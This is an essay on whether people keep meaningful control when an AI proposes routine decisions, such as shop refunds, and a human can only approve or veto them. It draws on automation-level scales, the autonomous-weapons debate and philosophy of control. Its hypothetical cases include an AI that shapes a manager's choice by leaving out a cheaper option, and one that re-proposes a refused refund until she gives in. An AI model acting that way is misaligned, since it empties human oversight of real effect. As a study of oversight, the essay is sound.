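# Do people keep meaningful control when an AI makes routine decisions and they can only say no?

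## What is handed over, and what is kept, when an AI must ask before it acts?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for someone as well as answering questions. It might pay invoices, book travel, file forms or run commands on a computer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Developers often limit that independence by adding a confirmation step, where the AI proposes an action and waits for a person to say yes or no. That person has a veto, which lets her refuse the action but not choose what happens instead.

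Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. OpenAI similarly advises developers to have agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large customer refunds, to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*.

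Small refunds are a better test of the person's control because they are routine, meaning frequent, familiar and individually low in stakes. Suppose an online shop handles 1,000 refund requests a month. An AI reads each request and proposes a decision, which the shop's manager must confirm before it takes effect. Ten of the proposals are harmful, for example because they send money to a fraudster or turn away a customer with a good claim, but the manager does not know which ten. If she works about 20 days a month, she sees about 50 proposals a day, including a harmful one roughly every second day. At one minute per proposal, the job takes her nearly 17 hours a month. If she judged every case perfectly, she would approve 990 proposals and reject 10.

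### The steps of a decision

Before the shop bought the AI, the manager did all the work herself. She noticed that a request had come in and needed an answer. She gathered the facts (the order, the customer's photograph, the shop's policy) and listed her options: pay in full, pay part, send a replacement, or decline. Then she chose one, acted on her choice, and perhaps checked some weeks later whether it had been a good one.

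Now the software detects the request, gathers the facts, lists the options and selects one. The manager says yes or no. After a yes, the software moves the money and writes the log that anyone reviewing the month would use. What happens after a no, called the fallback outcome, depends on the shop's setup. The request may go back to the AI for another try, go to a clerk, or go no further.

So the manager keeps one step, approval, which hardly existed before, because a person who decides alone does not approve her own choice as a separate act. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the first well-known scheme for dividing decisions between people and computers listed selecting, approving and starting an action as separate functions, alongside requesting options, getting them, and telling the person what had happened.

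Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, grouped the work more coarsely, into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. In the refunds example, the AI does almost all of the work except choosing an action, and the shop has kept only the last step of that choice. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The manager used to decide refunds and now judges proposals about them, which is a different skill, and she may not be as good at it.

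Her veto also does not cover requests the AI fails to raise. If the AI misfiles a customer's email, for example, no proposal appears on her screen for her to refuse.

### Three arrangements that people confuse

When people say a human can stop an AI, they may mean a confirmation step, a timed override or an off switch. These differ most in what happens when the human does nothing.

With a confirmation step, the AI cannot act until a person approves. If the manager is ill for half a month, about 500 requests pile up and no customer receives any money.

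An override is the power to halt or reverse an action that would otherwise go ahead. Under a timed override, the AI's decision takes effect after a set period unless she steps in, so her silence now counts as consent. During the same absence, the shop acts on all 500 or so proposals, about five of them harmful.

A manager with only an off switch can shut the system down but has no say over individual refunds. If she shuts it down to prevent one bad payment, she delays the good ones too. Her absence matters only if something goes wrong on a scale that would have led her to shut the system down.

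The usual way of ranking such arrangements comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described ten levels of automation. The original table filled three pages, but most later writers use the condensed list that Parasuraman and colleagues published. That list appears below, alongside the refunds example.

| Level | What the computer does | In the shop |
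|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager handles the request alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | It lists everything the policy allows |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It offers a refund or a replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests a refund, which she pays herself |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | She clicks yes and it pays |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It pays at five o'clock unless she objects |
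| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and sends her a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It pays, and she can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | It pays, and reports the cases it selects |
| 10 | Decides everything, whatever the person wants | It pays and sends no reports |

The confirmation step is level 5 and the timed override is level 6. The condensed list calls the level 6 power a "veto", but it is an override because the action goes ahead by itself. The wording of level 6 has changed over the years. In the original description, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce in a diagram, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list gives the human "a restricted time to veto". A refund that waits until the following evening fits both descriptions, but one that waits thirty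 seconds fits only the later one, and a manager who is away for those thirty seconds cannot override it. Johnson and colleagues add that the original phrase assumes that a person is watching the whole time, and that the diagram, oddly, includes no function for stopping.

An off switch has no level of its own in Sheridan and Verplank's table, because the table's title limits it to "a single elemental decisive step" and an off switch acts on the whole system. If a shop's manager has only an off switch, each refund is at level 7 or above, depending on what the manager is told about it.

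Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use software, calls the single dimension "mind-limiting" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and argues that designers can aim for both high automation and high human control. That seems right for many tools, but the more specific problem in the manager's case is that the scale shows where in the sequence she can say no, but not whether she ever would or whether she knows enough to do it well.

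The debate over autonomous weapons commonly uses a second set of terms, "in the loop" and "on the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a weapon with a human in the loop as one that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. In the shop, the confirmation step puts the manager in the loop and the timed override puts her on it. The off switch formally puts her on the loop too, but she may well be effectively out of it if she only glances at a monthly total. Human Rights Watch counts some on-the-loop weapons as effectively out-of-the-loop ones because their supervision is so limited.

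Newer scales for AI agents name their levels after the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) has five: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts the approver when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval for an action, and the approver may set in advance the conditions for asking. The observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The shop's manager, who confirms every refund, is an approver with an unusually heavy workload. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open question for the approver level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to sort their own agents by risk, already adopts the scale and ties stricter governance to the higher levels.

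Agents also move between levels, sometimes because a default setting changes. Claude Code has an auto mode in which, according to Anthropic, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic recommends it for long tasks and for "reducing prompt fatigue", and in recent versions terminal sessions start in this mode unless someone changes the setting. Users can still write rules that block particular actions in every mode, and Claude Code still asks them about a few kinds of action, but the second model decides whether to approve the rest.

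### Control kept, control shaped, control lost

A person who must approve an AI's proposal can keep full control of the decision. For example, a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photograph. The AI proposes a full refund and shows the manager the letter, the photograph, the order and the other remedies the policy allows. She reads them, thinks the shop ought to pay, and says yes. If the photograph had shown a kettle with limescale from a year's use, she would have said no and the shop would have kept the £40. Someone who saw only her click could not tell that she had full control, because that control lies partly in what she would have done with a different photograph.

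Now suppose the AI's summary leaves out that the customer said she would gladly take a replacement, which would cost the shop £15. The AI asks the manager only whether to refund £40. She reads everything on the screen and says yes, because she would rather pay than leave a customer with a broken kettle. She could have stopped the payment by saying no, but she would have chosen the replacement if she had seen that option. This is control shaped, meaning that the person's answer still decides the outcome, but the AI has influenced what it asks her, which alternatives she sees, or what she prefers.

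Suppose instead that the AI misplaces a decimal point and proposes £400 for the kettle. The manager is near the end of the day's fifty proposals and clicks yes without looking, although she does not want to pay £400. She has lost control. A person loses control when the outcome no longer depends on what they want, either because they would not refuse or because their refusal would not take effect. Here, the manager did not refuse. If the payment had left the shop's account as soon as the proposal appeared, she would have lost control even if she had read every word and pressed no.

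We can tell the two apart by asking what would have happened if the AI had made the same proposal but the manager had wanted something else. If the refund would have gone through anyway, she has lost control of it, though she may still be able to switch off the whole system. If her answer would have changed the result, we still need to ask how much of that answer came from the AI.

Some shaping of the choice is unavoidable, and much of it is harmless. Any assistant who prepares a file for a manager decides what goes on top. The shaping is more serious when the manager cannot check it. Johnson and colleagues raise this problem against the idea that fetching options is a humbler job than choosing among them. If whoever fetches the options can also filter them, and the recipient has no other way to learn what they were, it is not obvious who holds the power. *Does the human still make the decision?*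 raises a similar worry from practice. Its writer, benjosaur, builds software in government and has to ensure that "decision making is not delegated" to AI, but finds the rule hard to apply. When an AI sorts the public's replies to a consultation into themes, officials still make the final decision, but different themes might have led them to consider different policies.

Control is meaningful here if the system responds to the relevant human reasons and some person understands it and can answer for it. A manager's thousand approvals don't show whether she has this kind of control. One view is that she is in charge as long as she can always refuse, even if she rarely does, because nothing goes through without her permission. Another is that if she never refuses, her power to do so is a formality and the AI is making the decisions, even though it has to ask her first.

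## What makes human control meaningful rather than nominal?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports back to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" from there to one that fires based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

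*Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, argued that a promise of "human control" rules out very little, because someone always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission. Article 36 asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements. The people involved must have adequate information about the target and the likely effects, a human operator must start the attack with a positive action, and those people must be accountable for the outcome.

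The positive action resembles a confirmation step, and Article 36 did not think it was enough by itself. Its 2013 memo for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) made it a basic premise that pressing "fire" when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in a substantive sense.

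A person who can only say no is still "in the loop". In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that this phrase sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement and draws attention away from what people did earlier, when they built the system. He wants the US Department of Defense to use meaningful human control as its standard for targeting instead. Diplomats call human involvement that falls short of this "nominal human control". In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the UK's defence laboratory, Boardman and McNeish describe it as including a person mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame, when that person has little or no real influence.

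Governments have not yet agreed on a rule for autonomous weapons. An expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal nature, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to start negotiating a binding protocol. In November 2026, states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

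### Tracking: would the system have acted differently?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is an influential attempt to define the term. It adapts "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will on which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let that process include machines, so they assess the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

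Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They take the test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer about to win the Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he is the champion. Rain had in fact stopped play while you were making coffee, and the BBC was showing last year's final, which he also won. He does go on to win this year, so your belief is true, but you would have believed it even if he had lost. You therefore don't know it. Applied to refunds, the test has two parts:

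- If a claim were good, the shop would pay it.
- If a claim were not good, the shop would not pay it.

To pass, the system has to get the facts right (whether the kettle is cracked) and act on them as the relevant people would want (the shop pays for cracks but not for limescale).

A good record doesn't prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The shop's AI could have the same fault. Suppose the ten harmful proposals in a month are payments to fraudsters and every other customer deserved a refund. The AI was right 990 times out of 1,000, but paying everyone would have produced the same result, so the AI did not respond to fraud at all.

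If the manager approves everything, the shop doesn't respond to fraud either. If she refuses eight of the ten and approves the good claims, the shop responds fairly well even though the AI doesn't. The confirmation step therefore improves tracking only to the extent that her answers depend on the merits of the claims.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require perfect responsiveness, and their threshold varies with the purpose. The reasons the system follows also don't have to be its operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow society's traffic rules rather than its driver's interpretation of them. In the shop, the relevant reasons may be those behind the refund policy or consumer law, even if the manager would have preferred something else.

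### Tracing: does anyone understand the system and answer for it?

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he chose to drink knowing he would drive, and his responsibility traces back to that choice. Similarly, responsibility for a refund in June might trace back to someone's decision in March that the software was fit to issue refunds.

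Control can fail here without anyone intending harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the shop, the software company might know its AI cannot detect edited photographs and assume the shop checks them. The manager might know she is responsible for refunds but assume the AI checks the photographs. She could then approve all 1,000 proposals, and no one would meet the tracing condition for the payments based on edited photographs.

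Control is also possible without a confirmation step. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. M. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep enough control even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance in time and space, but doubt that following current procedures is enough. A commander would also have to understand, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

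Some existing weapons depend on control exercised in advance. Article 36 describes munitions that search an area for a heat signature and strike the first object that matches. The commander chooses the area but not the object. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there. Over a larger area or a longer time, the munition might strike something the commander didn't anticipate, such as a school bus.

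Suppose the shop's owner writes a rule that refunds any unopened item worth less than £20 as soon as the warehouse scans the returned parcel. She tests the rule, caps the monthly total, and accepts that she must answer for its mistakes. She also decides to tolerate the loss from the few people who will send back empty boxes. These refunds plausibly meet both conditions even though nobody confirms them. The manager confirms every payment based on edited photographs, but those payments meet neither condition.

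### Control as the power to step in

One objection is that a manager does not control a parcel refund, because nobody can stop it once the scanner has read the label. This treats control as the effective power to intervene. Boardman and McNeish report that a NATO research group defines human control similarly, as people being able to make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. An earlier NATO team identified six dimensions of control, all matters of degree: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. A manager who can only say no has little freedom of choice.

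In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person would need in order to do that reliably. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, and argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

The manager first needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button, but they count options that are real but unattractive. Her veto is real if refusing a refund keeps the money in the shop's account. If the AI proposes the same refund after each refusal until she gives in, her veto is close to a pseudo-option.

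She also needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient but not perfect knowledge of the situation she is deciding about. For the manager, this includes the evidence for the claim, the risks, and what happens if she refuses.

Self-control means the person overseeing the AI can choose any available action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues count the ability to stay attentive as part of this. They give the example of a job supervising driverless vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Checking refund proposals all month may well have the same effect.

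A manager's intentions also have to fit her role as overseer. If she earns a bonus for clearing the queue quickly, she might have the power, knowledge and self-control to catch a bad refund but not want to take the time.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together necessary and sufficient for moral responsibility. If the manager cannot see the customers' photographs, for example, she is not morally responsible for failing to stop a payment that only a photograph would have exposed, even if her name is in the log. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that accountability may encourage an overseer to pay attention, but that someone who has to file a report after each intervention may let errors through. A shop that requires a written reason for each refusal but not for each approval would create that incentive.

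More recent research applies these ideas to how overseers feel and how their jobs work. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This suggests that people's sense of responsibility depends partly on causal power and knowledge, though the experiment didn't measure how well people oversee. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the four conditions to assess its own advice on designing oversight work. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop a person with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

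### Where the accounts disagree

Under both accounts, an attentive manager with a complete file has control when she refuses bad refunds and approves good ones, but not when she approves refunds based on edited photographs she cannot check.

Suppose a warehouse worker notices that a box is empty but scans it before he can stop himself, and the scan triggers an immediate refund that nobody can halt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows that this refund can still be under meaningful human control, because the owner understood the refund rule, accepted this kind of loss and will answer for it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight are not met for the payment, because nobody has causal power over it. The owner can still oversee the rule, because Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as a form of oversight.

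Suppose a dishonest shop owner sets the AI to reject good claims from customers who rarely complain, and the manager knows this, approves of it and confirms each rejection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is responsible. By the same reasoning, the shop's AI would be under meaningful human control too. But Sterz and colleagues would call the manager's oversight ineffective because her intentions don't fit the role, though they would also hold her responsible.

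The power to intervene seems the better guide to whether the manager is in control. Tracking and tracing require only that some human's reasons guide the system and that some human understands it. That could be the owner or a designer, so the shop's refunds could be under meaningful human control without being under the manager's. But focusing on intervention can make a confirmation step look more valuable than it is. A well-tested rule might prevent more bad refunds than fifty hurried checks a day, even though it gives her no chance to say no.

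### Is tracking too vague to test?

Boardman and McNeish report that a scholar named Kwik and several states have complained that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous to be a good tool for making law. Writers have proposed many alternatives, including "appropriate", "sufficient" and "substantive" control. The phrase is also now used well beyond weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats it as a key concept for AI in general, and links it to accountability and to understanding how a system makes decisions.

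Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires "sufficient" responsiveness to the "relevant" reasons, and they acknowledge that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral question. Two people could know everything about the shop's system and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons, because only one of them thinks a loyal customer deserves more leniency. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers can put it into practice.

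*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that developers can work towards, in response to criticism that the concept is vague. One is an explicit "moral operational design domain", which describes the situations in which the system can operate and those in which it ought to. The shop might exclude claims that involve an injury, even if the AI could process them. Another is that people and AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits, so that the manager and the software use the same definition of "damaged" and she knows which photographs it cannot assess.

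They also ask that a person's responsibility not exceed her authority, and that her authority not exceed her ability. In their example, a manager has the final say over hiring but only signs off on an AI's recommendations, and so loses the ability to use that authority well. The refunds manager has the authority to refuse all 1,000 proposals, but if she can properly assess only 300 in the time available, the shop should not hold her responsible for the rest. The last property is that people can inspect the link between the AI's actions and human decisions. Whoever makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone investigating a bad refund should be able to find the decisions that led to it.

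These properties make some of the account easier to check. An auditor can see whether the shop wrote down its excluded cases and whether its logs identify the people who chose the settings. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundaries of a moral domain will remain blurred, and that a yes-or-no check can't establish whether a system stays inside them.

Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their definition, which also relies on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard its output. A single precise threshold would be wrong for one of them. Vagueness is reasonable in a general definition, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much effectiveness is enough.

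For refunds, at least, the shop could test tracking by changing one fact in each of 100 old requests and running them through the system again. The decision should change when a photograph of limescale replaces one of a crack, but not when the customer's surname changes. If the manager reviews the altered requests without knowing which ones they are, the shop tests her as well as the software. The shop has to decide beforehand which facts ought to matter, because the test can't determine that. This is much easier to decide for a refund policy than for a battlefield.

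People may be unable to meet even a clear standard. A post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018) lists the usual requirements for meaningful control over weapons, including reliable technology, accurate information and the ability to intervene in time. It then gives reasons to doubt that these can deliver meaningful control in practice, partly because of the limits of human cognition. The manager could have a working veto and a complete file, fully intend to use both, and still miss a bad refund because she has already read forty good ones that day.

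## Can a power that is almost never used still be control?

Suppose the shop's manager refuses two refunds in a year and approves the other 11,998. She may still have control over the refunds, rather than merely watching the AI decide them. A father who sits on a bench while his daughter plays near a pond has a good deal of control over whether she ends up in the water, even if he doesn't get up all afternoon. Several philosophers have argued that unused power of this kind is real power. Their arguments are stronger than the manager's approval rate might suggest, but they rest on assumptions that may not hold after she has reviewed forty refunds in a row.

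### Standby control

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the example of a herder who lets his cattle wander on open ground. The herder does nothing while they stay on good grass, and rides out only if some stray towards the road. Pettit calls this virtual control. A plainer name is standby control, which someone has when they do nothing while things go acceptably but would step in if they did not.

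Pettit developed the idea in a 1995 essay, *The virtual reality of homo economicus*, to solve a problem in economics. Economists often explain behaviour by self-interest, but people mostly help a friend or vote because it is customary, without working out what they stand to gain. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, suggests that people follow habit and custom until a decision threatens to seriously harm their interests. Then "alarm bells" ring, and they start to think about their own advantage and usually act on it.

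He questions his own model on whether such alarms exist and whether they would reliably bring self-interest into play. His examples of alarms are a situation that isn't routine, one in which the person has been harmed before, one in which similar people are doing better, and a gradual drift in the person's own behaviour. The manager could have an equivalent of each. A refund request might be for ten times the usual amount, or come from an address previously used to cheat the shop. A rival shop might lose half as much to fraud, or the average refund might creep up month by month. But she would see the last two only if someone gave her the figures, because neither shows up in any single proposal.

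On reliability, Pettit appeals to the view, widely accepted for two thousand years, that people look after themselves when they get the chance. There is no similarly established view about how keenly people look after a shop's refund budget.

Pettit also explains what a standby power does while it is idle. He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between posts that would push it back if anything knocked it off course, but nothing does. The posts explain why the ball would have kept to its line in a gust of wind, though not why it started rolling or why it is still going straight. Pettit calls this explaining the pattern's resilience. By the same reasoning, the manager's veto may be the reason the shop can count on sensible refunds if the software goes wrong, even if it explains nothing about what the shop paid last month, when every proposal was fine.

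In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) objects that in Pettit's examples the motive supposedly on standby was active all along. In one example, a golfer reconsiders a club membership when the fees go up, and Pettit thinks self-interest takes over at that point. Hindriks replies that people often compare fees before they join, so self-interest was probably involved from the start.

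Something similar could be true of the shop. If its AI learned from five years of the manager's decisions, its proposals may suit her because of those decisions, whether or not she now has a veto. A long run of acceptable refunds would then be evidence of her past control, but very weak evidence about whether she would catch a bad refund today.

### The kindly master

Pettit is better known for his work on freedom. He is the main figure in a modern republican school of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the school's central value is political liberty, understood as non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power.

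The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. If freedom is just the absence of interference, this slave is free as long as the kindness lasts. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that the slave is unfree however much latitude the master allows. According to the *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018), he thinks one person's capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another's choices compromises the other's freedom, even if the first person never uses it.

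Pettit makes the same point with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald denies his wife Nora nothing, but he has tremendous power over her. Prospect's *Book review* of Pettit's *Just Freedom* reports that Pettit would not call her free. Times Higher Education's *Just Freedom*, a review of the same book, compares this sort of freedom to that of a horse on a loose rein, which goes where it likes while its rider can take up the reins at any moment.

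If the master has real power over a slave he never orders about, I think the manager could have real power over refunds she never refuses. But power over someone is not the same as control over how things turn out. The master dominates the slave even if he is drunk most of the day, because the slave can't rely on his staying drunk. This is true whether or not he would interfere at the right moment. A manager who refuses refunds on a whim has the same kind of power over the shop's customers, and honest customers have reason to resent it, but she isn't controlling fraud.

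The argument is also about what domination does to people. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who would replace non-domination with non-subordination, holds that domination and subordination matter only when natural persons suffer them, and Pettit accepts this. So the argument doesn't imply that the manager dominates the software. A more modest claim does apply to her case, namely that a power can exist, and matter, without anyone using it.

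That claim also applies to the AI's unused powers. Suppose the software holds the shop's bank password and could pay customers without asking, but waits for the manager because its developers trained it to. Her say over refunds then depends on the software continuing to behave well, much as the slave's comfort depends on the master's mood. In Pettit's example, a drinker hands a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at a day's notice. The drinker controls the friend's refusals only if something besides the friend's goodwill ensures that the key comes back. In the shop, a payment system that releases no money without the manager's approval could serve that purpose.

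### The intervener who never intervenes

Philosophers of free will have a famous example of someone who could step in and never does. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) tried to refute the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. He began with Jones, who decides to do something and is then threatened with something terrible unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

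A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the punishment, so Frankfurt replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to choose something else, he will make Jones perform the action by whatever means work, such as hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that it would be unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, because Black played no part in what he did.

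Philosophers still argue about this. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* maintains that such stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires being able to do otherwise. Others argue that Jones did have a slight alternative, which philosophers call a flicker of freedom. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that Black needs some advance sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have avoided giving that sign.

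That dispute is about Jones. The manager is in Black's position and the AI is in Jones's, so the story is useful here for what it implies about Black. Frankfurt writes that whatever Jones is initially inclined to do, "Black will have his way." He also writes that everything happened just as it would have without Black there. Both statements are true, because Black guaranteed the result without contributing to it.

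John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) draws on Frankfurt's examples to argue that even someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can agree that responsibility need not require control. In a 1998 book that reuses the title, he and Mark Ravizza distinguished guidance control from regulative control. Guidance control is the reasons-responsive kind that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted. A person has regulative control only if she can make things turn out differently.

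Their example is a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. The learner turns right and the car goes right. The instructor is happy and does nothing, but if the learner had begun to turn any other way, he would have steered the car right himself. The learner has guidance control of the car, but she lacks regulative control because the car would have gone right whatever she did.

In the shop, the AI makes the routine decisions and the manager is in a position like the instructor's. She has some regulative control, since a refund that she refuses does not go out. But unlike the instructor and Black, who can both bring about the result they want, she can only prevent one she doesn't want. The shop's fallback outcome then applies, whether or not she likes it.

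Another difference is in the manager's favour. Black and the instructor do nothing at all, whereas at a confirmation step no money moves until she says yes. Under a timed override, she would be much more like Black. Her yes helps to cause every payment, and if she reads the file and approves because the kettle really is cracked, she has guidance control of the approval. If she clicks out of habit, the click still causes the payment, but she lacks guidance control because no reason guides the click.

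Black also has the advantage that Frankfurt makes him "an excellent judge of such things." In a footnote, Frankfurt suggests that Black might judge by Jones's face, which has always twitched before Jones chose one option and never before he chose the other. Black's whole power depends on that twitch or a similar sign. The manager needs such a sign too. If a genuine photograph of a cracked kettle and a doctored one look the same on her screen, she is in Black's position but lacks his power.

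### A veto in the brain

Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist, claimed that a veto is enough for free will. In experiments in the early 1980s, he asked people to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note the time on a fast-moving clock when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity that began to build about 550 milliseconds before the movement. People reported first feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before the movement.

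Libet concluded that the brain starts such movements unconsciously, but he thought a person still had time, perhaps a tenth of a second, to become aware of the urge and cancel it. He thought this ability to consciously stop a voluntary act was enough for responsibility, and pointed out that most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do.

The obvious objection is that the veto must have unconscious causes too. If the urge to move isn't free because it begins unconsciously, the decision to cancel it seems no freer. Libet replied that the veto might not need unconscious preparation of its own, but many critics considered this special pleading. In *There Is No Free Won't* (2013), Filevich, Kühn and Haggard reported that people's brain activity before a cue differed depending on whether they then responded at once or held back.

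Libet's view is useful for the manager because it suggests that someone can control an action that started elsewhere. If he is right, she doesn't lack control just because the AI originates every proposal. The objection is less troubling for her than for Libet, because her refusals can have causes as long as they are the right ones. If she says no because the order number on the photograph doesn't match the one on the claim, it doesn't matter that her brain spotted the mismatch before she was aware of it. If she says no because she is hungry, making the decision consciously wouldn't improve it.

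The analogy doesn't go much further. Libet's volunteers had only a fraction of a second, but they already knew they were about to flick a wrist. The manager has a minute, which she needs to work out what the AI's proposal would actually do, using a file the AI prepared.

### The glass in the foam

The herder, Black and the instructor would all notice if things went wrong, be able to do something about it, and want to. The philosophers stipulate these three conditions, which is legitimate in an invented example. Sterz and colleagues require much the same in their four conditions for effective oversight.

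A standby power fails if any one of the things it needs is missing. Another of Pettit's comparisons, according to Hindriks, is a heating system that comes on only when the room is well away from its target temperature. If the sensor is next to the oven, the house will be cold even if the boiler works perfectly.

A natural answer is that the manager can refuse whether or not she is paying attention today. The philosophy of dispositions helps here. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a fragile glass's tendency to break when dropped. If someone packs the glass in foam, it is still fragile, because the glass itself hasn't changed, but it won't break if the box falls off the table. Philosophers say that the foam masks the glass's fragility. Such cases are a problem for the definition philosophers once hoped to give, that a thing is fragile if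 it would break when dropped.

An inattentive manager's veto may be masked in the same way. She can recognize a bad refund claim, her "no" button works, and she would use it on a quiet morning with one file to review. With fifty proposals a day and a ringing phone, she wouldn't. It can therefore be true that she can refuse a refund but false that she would refuse a bad one.

I think control depends on whether people would actually stop a bad decision, not just on whether they could. A shop that lets an AI make its payments wants to know whether money will leave its account when it shouldn't, and the ability to block a payment doesn't help if it won't be used.

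The ability still matters for deciding how much to blame the manager for a bad payment and, above all, what the shop can do next. If her veto is only masked because she has too many proposals to review, the shop can remove that obstacle, for example by sending her ten a day. But if she has spent two years approving refunds without judging any, she may no longer know what a faked receipt looks like. In that case she has lost the ability itself, and a shorter queue won't be enough to restore her veto.

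### Limits without choices

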